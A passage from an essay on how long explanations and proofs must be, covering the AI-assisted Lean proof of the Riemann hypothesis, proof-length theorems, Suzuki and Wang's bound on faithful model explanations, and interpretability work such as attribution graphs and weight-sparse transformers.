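| Compact | 792 | 76,000 | 4 weeks |

The new editions prove the same five theorems as the original, and the compact one passed the same kinds of check. They are also easier to recheck. Jay reports that the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud machine, while the new code takes one to two hours on 12 cores with 24 gigabytes of memory.

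The readable edition's code is four times as long as the compact edition's, even without comments and blank lines, which the table leaves out. With those lines included, the readable edition comes to 477,000 lines and the compact one to 113,000. The readable edition also has many more comments, including guides to help readers find their way around. About the difference in the code, Jay says only that the readable edition has a clearer structure and that the team wrote the compact one to be as short as possible. Presumably the readable edition states more intermediate results and spells out steps that the compact one combines. The original is far longer than either, and only one of its files has any comments.

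As of 26 November, the new proof had no accompanying paper and, according to Jay, no mathematician had read it through. Dehaye, who worked on the zeta function about fifteen years ago, looked at it and found it much shorter but "still not the proof I would find elegant". By that date, contributors had made more than 2,000 further changes to the readable edition, but it was still about 480,000 lines long, and the number of declarations behind the final theorem had fallen by only 1.5%. Dehaye thinks that small edits have stopped helping and that further progress needs a bigger idea.

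A shorter proof may well exist. A developer quoted by Jay, working alone with an OpenAI model, had finished about 70% of a proof in 35,000 lines when Sernau published. At that rate the full proof would have been about 50,000 lines, although the remaining 30% might have been the hardest part.

The last section's figure of 250,000 pages for the written version, which came from Alpöge's announcement, is also wrong. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that three days later he said it had been a joke. The real length was 60,000 pages, about four times Axiom's figure for the original classification of finite simple groups, not 17 times. Alpöge added, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end", and Sernau's editions suggest he was right.

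The joke has already spoiled at least one estimate. Jay took 14.7 million lines of the original to correspond to 250,000 pages and concluded that the compact edition would fill less than 1,300. With the corrected figure, the same calculation gives

60,000 pages × 76,000 lines ÷ 14,700,000 lines ≈ 310 pages.

A line of the compact edition probably contains more mathematics than a line of the original, so a version that people could follow would be longer than the compact edition.

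### Why a short text can take a long time to read

The bakery needed only 20 extra bits to state the rule about public holidays because its readers already had a calendar with the holidays marked. For a reader without one, the bakery would have to list the 20 dates at 10 bits each, and the longer rule would save no bits.

The Riemann proof depends on its readers' knowledge in the same way. The volunteers who mapped the original found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of it, according to Jay. The rest builds the tools for that argument, many of them established theories that nobody had yet added to Lean's library. If the library had already contained them, Alpöge's proof could have been more than 90% shorter, but no easier for someone who doesn't know the theories. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whose comment Torres summarises, said that the argument draws on most of the number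 theory of the last 50 years. Theorists can usually ignore the constant that separates one programming language from another, but the corresponding difference between human readers might be several years of graduate study.

A reader with the right background may still need a long time to work out what a short text implies. Most people who have studied mathematics have spent an afternoon working out steps that a text skipped with the words "it is easy to see that". Omitting those steps shortens the text, but every reader then has to reconstruct them. Similarly, in the alien experiments, named concepts made each line simpler but slowed readers down.

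In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure of this kind of work called *logical depth*, which is roughly the time it takes to produce an object from its shortest description, or from one nearly as short. A row of a million zeros is shallow, because a short program prints it almost at once. A million random digits are shallow too, because their shortest program contains the digits and prints them. A deep object has a short description but takes a long computation to produce from it. The shortest Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis might be extremely deep, if there is no faster way to find it than the search described above.

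Heule and his colleagues published a 68-gigabyte certificate from which anyone can reconstruct their 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples. The certificate is about 3,000 times smaller than the full proof, but both are too long for a person to read, and anyone who downloads the certificate has to do a lot of computing before they can check it.

Kolmogorov complexity and logical depth describe the object and say nothing about who is reading. Xu, Zhao and colleagues included the reader in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). Their measure, *V-information*, starts from a set V of prediction methods that a particular reader is able to use. It asks how much a text improves the best predictions the reader can make with those methods. For instance, suppose an auditor has no idea whether a model will answer yes or no to each of many questions. That is 1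 bit of uncertainty per question. With an explanation, the auditor predicts the answer correctly 90% of the time and knows how reliable these predictions are. The remaining uncertainty is

−0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

so the explanation gave this auditor about 0.53 bits of usable information per question. It might give another auditor none.

Unlike information in classical information theory, V-information can increase when a message is processed. For example, deciphering a coded letter makes its contents usable by people who couldn't break the code. Similarly, a longer version of a proof can contain more V-information for a given reader than a shorter, logically equivalent one. That would justify the extra 224,000 lines in Sernau's readable edition, if readers do find it easier to understand.

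Finzi, Qiu and colleagues applied a similar idea to the two-part code in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026). They look for the shortest two-part description whose rule can run within a time limit. The length of the rule is the data's *epiplexity*, the amount of structure an observer with that much time can learn from it. The length of the rest measures how much of the data still looks random to that observer. The output of a good encryption program has almost no epiplexity, even though the program is short, because no observer can find the pattern within the time limit.

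Both measures come from machine learning, where researchers can specify exactly which prediction methods a model may use or how long it may run. Nobody can list all the inferences a human reader is able to make, which vary with expertise and fatigue. For human readers, these measures are mainly a reason to test an explanation on the people who will use it, as the experiments on simulatability did, instead of counting its lines.

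### Parts with small interfaces

Good structure can make an explanation easier to check without making it shorter. In *Modularity in Mathematics* (2020), the logician Jeremy Avigad compared mathematics with well-designed software. A system is *modular* if it consists of parts that affect one another only in limited ways. Each part has an interface, which contains everything about it that the other parts depend on. A theorem's interface is its statement, so someone who uses the theorem can ignore its proof.

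The personnel program with the counter had a bad interface, because its documentation didn't mention the other routine that relied on the counter. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) returns to this kind of problem forty years after studying that program with Soloway. He hopes that what researchers learned about understanding programs will help with proofs, because logicians have found deep links between the two and a Lean proof can be viewed as a program.

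Some readers of the Riemann proof have already begun to divide it up. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) maps the original in 14 components and sums up the argument in three steps:

1. A long argument from number theory puts an upper limit on certain sums over the prime numbers. The limit applies throughout particular ranges, and there are such ranges as far out as you like.
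2. If the zeta function were 0 at an input with a real part above ½, those sums would break the limit. So it has no such zeros.
3. The zeta function has a symmetry that pairs each remaining zero on one side of ½ with one on the other. Since there are none above ½, there are none below it either, apart from the negative even numbers.

Almost all the difficulty is in the first step. The atlas's author had Lean check the other two steps separately, with the limit as an assumption. The second half of the proof therefore depends on the first only through the limit. An analyst can study how the limit leads to the Riemann hypothesis without knowing the number theory behind it, and a number theorist can study the first half without following the analysis.

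Rubinstein is making a similar division in more detail. In his working guide, written with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini, he derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and two easier estimates. He reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical language, without proving it, and notes which facts he takes from the Lean code. A mathematician could try to understand just one of the thirteen. The guide grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 the next day, when Rubinstein added an account of how the construction works and a complete treatment of its simplest case.

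Modularity can conflict with brevity. Every interface adds length, and Sernau made many of his cuts by ignoring the boundaries between modules. An auditor should usually prefer to keep those boundaries, even if the proof is longer. If the readable edition were split evenly into 14 parts, each would have about 21,000 lines and take 43 hours to read at 500 lines an hour. Fourteen people could read the whole proof in about a week, provided that checking each part required only the statements of the other parts and the definitions used in those statements.

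### Does a proof that nobody understands give us knowledge?

De Toffoli and Duede's objection to the Riemann proof is about more than the definition of "proof". They write that mathematicians value proofs because a proof gives them a reason to believe a theorem without relying on anyone's testimony. In principle, a mathematician can check the whole argument alone, but only if people can understand it. A reader can't check 17 million lines this way, and has to trust the checkers and the people who built them.

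The other side, which includes the Lean and Mathlib communities, accepts the certificate and expects the ideas to come later. Torres's roundup summarises a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expected the proof to hold up but thought that distilling its ideas would take years. In the same roundup, the journalist Konstantin Kakaes predicted that mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it.

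De Toffoli and Duede are right that this is a different relationship to a theorem, but their standard is hard to meet in practice, and they acknowledge that mathematicians often trust one another for tools from outside their own field. Alpöge's case is new because at first there was no expert to ask, whereas a mathematician who wanted to know why a step in the classification of finite simple groups worked could usually find someone who understood it. So it seems best to say that mathematicians now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true but don't yet know why.

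Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, writes that knowing a statement is true can have enormous value even if the proof isn't illuminating. He doubts that anyone could rank all proofs from good to bad, because a long, ugly proof and a short, conceptual one can serve different purposes. But if an AI settled a question that had bothered him for years and he still couldn't see why the answer was true, he would not consider the work done.

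Terence Tao treats understanding as a matter of degree. His *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published on the day of Alpöge's release, ranks three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were. A readable proof about the Euler equations for fluids comes first, followed by a readable but incomplete proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, and then the Riemann proof.

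Mathematicians have understood at least one major AI proof quickly. In October OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that has most of the same consequences. Less than two weeks later, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that experts had worked through it. The proof uses hidden connections between old concepts, although the experts had expected it to need new ones. It relies partly on techniques pioneered by two of those experts, Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn, so they began with much of the necessary background. The magazine also described the proof as an exception among recent AI proofs. For these reasons, it is weak evidence about how long the Riemann proof will take to understand.

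Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof. But reading the proof closely could take years, and mathematics has mostly rewarded people for proving things first. Tao argued in a lecture this summer, which McBurnett quotes, that mathematicians should give more weight to digestion, including finding a theorem's "right proof rather than its first proof". *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes giving "motivated explanations" academic credit comparable to what people used to get for solving open problems.

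AI could also do some of this work, and Claude wrote all the documentation in Sernau's readable edition. But Idrissi, who uses language models a lot in his research, finds that when they explain mathematics, they spend several paragraphs on elementary details and mention the key point only in passing. The steps with the longest comments in the readable edition may therefore not be the most important ones.

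## Is there always an explanation short enough to read?

Logicians have proved that some statements have only extremely long proofs in a given system. In 2026 Suzuki and Wang published a theorem that seems to put a similar limit on explanations of AI models.

### Gödel's speed-up theorem

Consider this sentence: "Peano arithmetic has no proof of this sentence shorter than a googolplex symbols." Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and a googolplex is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. If a shorter proof existed, the sentence would be false, and Peano arithmetic would have proved a falsehood. So if Peano arithmetic proves only true sentences, there is no shorter proof and the sentence is true.

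Peano arithmetic can also prove the sentence, by checking every string of fewer than a googolplex symbols and confirming that none is a proof of it. That proof is at least a googolplex symbols long, while the argument above took a few lines. The short argument assumes that Peano arithmetic is trustworthy, which Peano arithmetic can't prove about itself.

Kurt Gödel stated a general result of this kind in 1936. It concerns a series of systems of arithmetic. Statements in the first are only about numbers, those in the second can also be about sets of numbers, those in the third can also be about sets of those sets, and so on. For any computable function, such as 2ⁿ, each system has infinitely many theorems whose shortest proof in that system is longer than 2ⁿ, but which have a proof of some length n in the next system up. If the proof in the higher system had 100 symbols, any proof in the lower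 one would have more than 2¹⁰⁰.

The googolplex sentence is artificial, as such examples typically are. In *The Lengths of Proofs*, Pudlak (1998) wrote that the ideal result would be a proof that a theorem like the four-colour theorem has no short proof in standard set theory. He considered this a very distant goal, since logicians could rule out short proofs only for artificial statements or in very weak systems. Gödel's theorem therefore gives us little reason to think that the Riemann hypothesis lacks a short proof.

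### Boolos's curious inference

In 1987 the philosopher George Boolos published an example that doesn't refer to itself. Ketland (2005), in *Some more curious inferences*, sets it out in full. A certain property belongs to the number 1, and whenever it belongs to a number, it belongs to the next one as well. Therefore it belongs to the number f(5, 5). The remaining premises define f, which grows extremely fast:

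- f(1, x) is 2x.
- f(2, x) is 2ˣ.
- f(3, x) is a tower of x twos, each the exponent of the one below, so f(3, 4) is 65,536.
- f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos.

A tower of just five twos is already a number with 19,729 digits, and f(5, 5) is far larger than f(4, 4).

The conclusion is still obvious, because the property spreads to every number and f(5, 5) is a number. First-order logic, the most basic kind that includes "for all", can't express this reasoning directly, because it allows general claims about numbers but not about sets of numbers. Boolos estimated that any first-order proof would need at least f(4, 4) symbols.

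Second-order logic can also talk about sets, and there the proof takes less than a page:

1. Let N contain whatever belongs to every set that includes 1 and, for each number in it, the next number too.
2. Show that if n and x are in N, then f(n, x) is also in N.
3. It follows that f(5, 5) is in N.
4. The numbers with the property form a set of the kind described in step 1, so everything in N has the property, including f(5, 5).

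Neither the premises nor the conclusion mentions N, so somebody had to think of it. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2025) report that software could prove Boolos's inference automatically once people had supplied one or two suitable definitions.

Ketland adds some everyday cases. If 100 people each live in one of 99 houses, at least two of them share a house. In first-order logic without numbers or sets, the shortest proof of this would probably have more than 100 million symbols, which would take about two months to read day and night. Even stating in this logic that Cambridge University Library has at least a million books would take a line of print about 10 kilometres long.

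People easily accept Boolos's inference, and he took this as strong evidence that they don't reason in first-order logic. His example also shows that an explanation's length in one language can be a very poor guide to the length it needs in another.

### Proofs without lemmas

A lemma is a smaller result that a proof establishes once and can then use repeatedly. Suppose a climber who can reach one rung of a ladder can always reach the next. To show that the climber can get from the ground to rung 1,024, a proof without lemmas applies this rule 1,024 times. A proof with lemmas first uses the rule twice to show that the climber can go up two rungs from anywhere. Using that lemma twice gives four rungs, using the four-rung lemma twice gives eight, and the tenth lemma gives 1,024, for a total of about 20 steps.

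A new concept can save even more steps. A number n is *good* if the climber can always go up another 2ⁿ rungs. Zero is good, because 2⁰ is 1. If n is good, so is n + 1, because going up 2ⁿ rungs twice is the same as going up 2ⁿ⁺¹. Good numbers therefore obey the same rule as the rungs, so the same method works on them. A number m is *very good* if adding 2ᵐ to a good number always gives another good number. Four short steps, from 0 up to 4, show that 4 is very good. Since 0 is good, 0 + 2⁴ = 16 is also good, and the climber can reach rung 2¹⁶, or 65,536. With a third concept of the same kind, four short steps lead to rung 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, a number with 19,729 digits.

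The ladder is a simplified version of a construction that Pudlak uses to show how much longer proofs can get without lemmas. Logicians call the step that applies a lemma a *cut*. In 1935 Gerhard Gentzen showed how to rewrite any first-order proof without cuts, a result known as cut elimination. *Making proofs without Modus Ponens*, by Carbone and Semmes, explains that every formula in the rewritten proof is part of the statement it proves, apart from substitutions for variables. Someone reading the rewritten proof therefore never has to learn an extra concept like "very good".

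In the late 1970s Richard Statman and V. P. Orevkov showed that no fixed number of nested exponentials limits how much longer a proof can become when its lemmas are removed. *Lower bounds for lengthening of proofs after cut-elimination* (Orevkov, 1979) gives a formula with a proof of at most 253 steps. Proving the same formula by resolution, a method without lemmas that many automatic provers use, takes at least 10¹⁹²⁰⁰ clauses.

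The extra length is mostly repetition. Carbone (1999) describes lemma-free proofs as many copies of the same blocks, which may in turn be made of copies of smaller blocks. A program can sometimes use this repetition to find a lemma. *Algorithmic Introduction of Quantified Cuts* (Hetzl, Leitsch and colleagues, 2014) describes an algorithm that does this and can make a proof exponentially shorter. Sernau's method for shortening the Riemann proof was broadly similar.

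In all these examples a short proof exists, but finding it takes a stronger assumption, a richer language or a good lemma. No theorem could show that a true claim lacks a short proof in every system, because somebody could add the claim itself as an axiom. Such a proof would explain nothing, so it is more useful to ask how short a proof can be for readers who accept certain assumptions and know certain concepts. New concepts also take time to learn, as the experiments with aliens showed.

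### Suzuki and Wang's theorem

Suzuki and Wang's theorem is about a model's behavior rather than a mathematical claim. They argue that four conditions can't all hold: the model works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is completely faithful, and people can interpret that explanation. They treat shortness as necessary for interpretation, so they only need to show that the explanation must be long when the other three conditions hold.

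In words, the model's average log-perplexity plus the average length of a completely faithful explanation is at least the average conditional Kolmogorov complexity of the correct outputs, apart from small terms. In symbols, with lengths in bits:

E[−log₂ Q(Y | X)] + E[L|e| + 2 log₂(L|e| + 1)] ≥ E[C(Y | X)] + c

- **X and Y** are an input, such as a prompt, and the output that the environment pairs with it, such as a correct answer. E is the average over such pairs.
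- **Q(Y | X)** is the probability that the model gives Y when the input is X. The log-perplexity, −log₂ Q(Y | X), is low if the model tends to give the correct answer.
- **e** is a completely faithful explanation of how the model responds to X. A fixed program must be able to calculate from it the probability of every output, as precisely as anyone wants. It has |e| characters of at most L bits each, and L is 7 for plain English text.
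- **C(Y | X)** is the length of the shortest program that produces Y when given X.
- **c** is a constant that doesn't depend on the model, the input or the output.

The proof uses the explanation to compress the correct answer, Y. Suppose you already have X and I want to send you Y. I send you the explanation, and your computer uses it to calculate how likely the model is to give each possible answer. Shannon–Fano–Elias coding, a standard method, then assigns short codewords to likely answers and long ones to unlikely answers. An answer with a probability of 1 in 1,024 gets a codeword of about 10 bits, because −log₂(1/1,024) is 10. I send you the codeword for Y, and you look up the answer it stands for.

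The explanation and the codeword together describe Y to someone who has X, so they can't be shorter than the shortest such description, which has length C(Y | X). The term 2 log₂(L|e| + 1) covers the bits that mark where the explanation ends, and c covers the fixed decoding programs. This is a two-part code like the bakery's, with the explanation as the rule and the codeword as the exceptions.

### How long does the explanation have to be?

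The bound can't be much larger than the length of the output, because one way to describe an output is to write it out. Take an answer of 1,000 tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model produces. If the model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 131,072, which is 2¹⁷, a token takes 17 bits to write down. Even if the log-perplexity is zero, the explanation then has to be no longer than about

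1,000 tokens × 17 bits ÷ 7 bits a character ≈ 2,400 characters.

Someone could read that in about two minutes. The table repeats the calculation for longer outputs, ignoring the small terms and assuming nonstop reading at the speed Suzuki and Wang use.

| Length of output | Most the bound could require | Time to read |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 2,400 characters | 2 minutes |
| 1 million tokens | 2.4 million characters | 37 hours |
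| 1 billion tokens | 2.4 billion characters | 4 years |

Suzuki and Wang don't work through an example like this, but their definitions are consistent with it. If a model always gives the same answer to a prompt, a copy of that answer is a completely faithful explanation of how the model responds, even though it tells the reader nothing about why the model answers that way.

The actual bound is usually lower than the table's figures. For example, if the environment's output is a record of 1,000 fair coin tosses, its complexity is about 1,000 bits, but a model that treats all sequences as equally likely also has a log-perplexity of 1,000 bits. The two cancel, and "it imitates a fair coin" is a sufficient explanation. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that if they replaced complexity with entropy, which measures how unpredictable the outputs are on average, their inequality would imply nothing about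 the length of the explanation. To show that their version can be stronger, they use a single fixed output that has no short description.

The bound also ignores computing time. Suppose a prompt asks for the shortest Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, with ties broken alphabetically. The search program described in the last section would eventually produce that proof, so the proof's conditional complexity is tiny and the theorem allows a tiny explanation, but nobody could use that explanation. Suzuki and Wang leave limits on computing time to future work.

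The theorem implies more when a model must store many unrelated facts. Suzuki and Wang point out that an explanation of the whole model must be at least as long as the longest one needed for a single prompt, apart from a constant. This still implies very little for a chatbot that gives short answers, but we can get a stronger bound by treating a long list of questions as one prompt. Suppose a model can recite the phone numbers of a million people, and each number is ten random digits. One phone number takes about 33 bits, so all of them take about 33 million. Any complete explanation of the model must contain the equivalent of all these numbers, which would take three days to read nonstop.

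Large language models store a great many facts of this kind, so Suzuki and Wang are probably right that no short text could explain everything such a model does. Their theorem doesn't establish this by itself, because nobody can calculate the complexity of the environment in practice. They hypothesize that the environment is complex enough, and their evidence is that text generation worked poorly until large language models arrived.

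### Explaining one property

An auditor usually wants to know something much narrower than the probability of every output. For example, a bank may want to know whether its AI system ever sends money without a person's approval. Suppose a huge model can reach the payment system only through a ten-line program, which rejects any payment that lacks a valid approval. An auditor who reads those ten lines and confirms there is no other route can answer the bank's question without knowing anything about the model's weights.

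Suzuki and Wang's theorem doesn't rule out a short explanation that is true but incomplete, because nobody could use that explanation to calculate the model's outputs.

Some properties may have no short explanation. Imagine a circuit with 300 switches and the claim that no combination of switches sets off its alarm. One combination that sets it off would disprove the claim, but proving it means ruling out all 2³⁰⁰ combinations, and nobody knows whether true claims of this kind always have proofs of manageable length. Pudlak cites Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow's 1979 theorem that some proof system has short proofs for all such true claims if and only if two classes of problems, NP and coNP, are the same. Most researchers in the field expect that they are different. "Short" here means that the proof's length grows no faster than some fixed power of the claim's size, so even a short proof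 could be too long for a person to read.

That theorem is about the worst case, and a claim about a vast number of cases can have a proof much shorter than a list of the cases. For example, Peano arithmetic can prove that none of its own proofs with up to n symbols leads to a contradiction. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with n, but Pudlak showed that the length of this argument grows only as a power of n. The argument shows that the axioms are true and that each rule leads from true statements to true statements, so it doesn't have to search through the possible proofs. An auditor can use the same kind of argument if a system's designers have given the system a rule that every action must follow.

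Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should explain only the parts of a model's behavior that matter for its use, and that governance should assume that AI explanations are never completely faithful. They also mention using a simpler model that people can explain completely when worse performance is acceptable.

Their advice seems sensible as long as regulators don't confuse incomplete explanations, such as the account of the payment program, with false ones, such as the bank's letter in the first section. The theorem is a reason to accept incomplete explanations, but not false ones.

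## How long are the explanations we have of neural networks?

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out from a network's weights the steps it follows. They can now explain most of what a tiny network does, or a small part of what a large one does. Some explanations of tiny networks are precise enough to use in a proof.

### Proofs about finding the largest number

For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to read a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network has about 8,300 weights, and on average the networks are right 99.92% of the time. The researchers wanted to prove that a network is right on at least a certain share of the 16.8 million possible lists.

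These networks are easy to describe roughly. A transformer's *attention* mechanism takes a weighted average of information from different positions in the input. In these networks, a number's weight is multiplied by about 3.4 each time the number increases by 1, so the largest number dominates the average. The network then copies the dominant number to its output. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only one list in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers.

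Gross and colleagues tested how far this description could shorten a proof. Each proof combines a general argument, which a person can read, with a calculation on the network's weights, which a computer does. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

The brute-force proof needs no description at all, because the computer simply runs the network on every list.

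A much shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes an average. The network's output for the list 50, 12, 30, 7 is a blend of its outputs for simpler lists, such as 50, 12, 12, 7 and 50, 30, 30, 7. If the network's answer is 50 for all the simpler lists, it must also be 50 for the original list. So the computer only has to check lists with at most three different numbers. The proof also saves work by assuming the worst order for each list, which weakens the result only slightly because order hardly matters.

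The shortest proofs use the whole description. Small numbers get so little attention that the computer can treat all numbers well below the largest as one case and assume the worst about them. The last row of the table shows the best result of this kind.

| Proof | Operations | Time at one operation a second | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every list | 140 trillion | 4.5 million years | 99.9% |
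| Lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 13 months | 95.3% |
| Full description of the mechanism | 2 million | 24 days | 70.2% |

Nobody would do these calculations by hand, and a person who trusts the computer only has to read the argument. The number of operations still indicates how much the computer must check case by case where the researchers have no general explanation. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs needed more understanding of the network but gave weaker guarantees. The networks are right far more than 70% of the time, and the gap comes from details that the description leaves out.

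Among proofs of the same length, those for networks that fitted the simplified description more closely gave stronger guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to measure how accurate and simple any explanation of this kind is. This test is useful because it doesn't depend on whether anyone finds the explanation convincing.

### Why leftover noise blocked shorter proofs

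To decide how much each number counts, the network multiplies several matrices, which are tables of weights. Each matrix is close to a simple pattern, with small errors that look random. Multiplying the full matrices on a computer shows that the combined error is small. A shorter proof uses only the simple patterns. Without an explanation of why the errors stay small, it must allow for the worst case, in which they all reinforce one another. Gross and colleagues calculated a worst-case error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless.

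A carpenter who stacks 100 boards, each cut to within 1 mm of the right thickness, has a similar problem. If the errors are random, the stack will almost always be within 20 mm of the right height. But without measuring the stack, the carpenter can only guarantee that it is within 100 mm. Measuring the stack is like multiplying out the network's matrices, which is the long calculation the researchers were trying to avoid.

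Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, this would be a serious obstacle for larger networks, where errors can build up over many more layers. They suggest settling for claims about what typically happens. Such claims may be enough for an auditor worried about accidents, but less so for one worried that somebody will search for inputs on which the errors reinforce one another.

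### How long should a dictionary of features be?

A single neuron in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things. A likely reason is *superposition*, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite the first network's activity as a sum of a few *features* from a long dictionary. Many of the features correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas.

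If researchers reward the autoencoder only for accuracy and for using few features at a time, it will favour an enormous dictionary, in the extreme case one with a separate entry for every input. Ayonrinde and Pearce (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose judging a dictionary by description length instead, just as the length of the bakery's record included both the rule and the exceptions.

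They tried this on images of handwritten digits. A dictionary of memorised digits describes each image with very few entries, but it is about as long as the collection of images. A dictionary of tiny fragments is short, but each image needs a long list of them. The best dictionary by their measure was between these extremes. Its features were line segments, which a person might also use to describe a 4 or a 7.

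Ayonrinde and Pearce also require that people be able to understand each feature separately, which description length doesn't measure. The flu model in the first section fails this requirement because the meaning of its weight on vaccination depends on the other inputs.

### Attribution graphs

In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for explaining how a language model chose a particular word. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model of the time. The researchers replaced part of the model with a dictionary of 30 million features. For each prompt they then drew an *attribution graph*, in which most points are active features and the links show how strongly one feature affects another.

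For example, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku outputs "Austin". In the graph for this prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote the output "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on features for California, the output changed to "Sacramento".

The full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of links. Ameisen and colleagues prune it by removing about 90% of the points, which reduces the behavior it explains by only 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of points and tens of thousands of links. At SmartBear's rate of 500 lines an hour, reading a graph with 20,000 links would take 40 hours.

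Researchers read only part of the graph. They follow the strongest paths in an interactive viewer and group similar features by hand until they have a diagram small enough to print. According to Anthropic, this takes a few hours for a prompt of a few dozen words. Beginners can take longer, and *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* describes several days of labelling by hand in a first experiment. Each graph explains the choice of one token. At two hours a graph, explaining an answer of 1,000 tokens would take 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work.

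Even then, much of the answer would remain unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they think even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The graphs show what information the attention mechanism moved, but not why. They also describe the replacement model, which may work differently from the original. The researchers therefore treat each graph as a source of hypotheses and test these on the original model, as they did with Texas and California.

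Language models can now do much of the labelling. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had GPT-5 mini describe each feature in a graph and sort the features into groups. This cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with about 585 features. On 100 questions like the one about Dallas, GPT-5 mini found a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 cases. It missed the relevant features in two of the other cases, and the third had none.

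Patel and colleagues also compared their automatic groups with groups that people had made for 15 graphs. Given a description of a group, a language model had to pick the five of ten texts that activated the group's features. It scored around 82% with both kinds of group, while guessing would give 50%. This shows that the automatic groups are coherent, but it's weaker evidence that they help people, because the judge was a language model. On arithmetic problems, the automatic labels were too coarse to capture the known mechanism.

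The researchers then generated graphs for 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia and had another language model choose the most interesting ones. They looked at ten and found two worth reporting. In one, the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the sentence had not mentioned water, which suggests the model was already preparing to name a river. Labelling all 1,000 graphs by hand would have taken 1,000 to 2,000 hours. But the language model chose graphs by how interesting they were, so an auditor couldn't conclude much about whether the other 990 showed dangerous behavior.

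### Training networks to have simpler circuits

Other researchers change the network so that there is less to explain. In November 2025, OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, leaving as few as one in 1,000 nonzero. They then looked for the smallest part of the network, or *circuit*, that could do each of 20 simple tasks. Circuits in the sparse networks were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

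In one task, the network has to close quoted text with the same kind of mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another shows which kind it is. At the end of the text, the attention mechanism uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the information from the second. A person can check this circuit on one page. But its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the explanation covers only the 9 that matter for this task.

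Another circuit counts how deeply a list of brackets is nested by averaging the number of opening brackets over the text so far. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list would dilute this average, and predicted that the network would then start failing to detect the nesting. Both this network and ordinary networks of similar ability failed in this way. The researchers understood the circuit well enough to predict where it would fail, which nobody had done for the asthma rule in the pneumonia model.

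Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits, each of which took roughly a day of a researcher's time. A sparse network needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary one of the same ability. They don't expect sparse networks ever to match the best models, and had not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They have had some early success in linking a sparse network to an ordinary one, so that changing a readable part of the sparse network has the expected effect on the ordinary one. They also acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

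In July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tested how many of the remaining weights have a short description. The researchers set one weight to zero and recorded where the network's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short Python function, such as one that picks out certain words, to describe where the weight matters. To test this description, the researchers restored the weight only in the places it picked out. The description passed if this undid most of the damage and restoring the weight everywhere else undid little. It also had to work on text the language model had not seen.

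| Network | Weights with a reliable short description |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse network | 15% |
| Sparse network trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary network trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 0.4% |

The share was higher, about a quarter, among the sparse networks' most important weights. That is a large improvement on ordinary networks, but most weights still have no reliable description. Suppose a sparse network has 50,000 nonzero weights and 15% have a one-line description. A person could read those 7,500 lines in 15 hours at SmartBear's rate. That person would then know when each of these weights matters, but not how the weights work together.

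### Would AI made of readable parts be easier to audit?

People who worry about AI often blame "giant inscrutable matrices" for this difficulty. AI built from parts that people can read, such as logical rules or ordinary code, would supposedly be much easier to audit.

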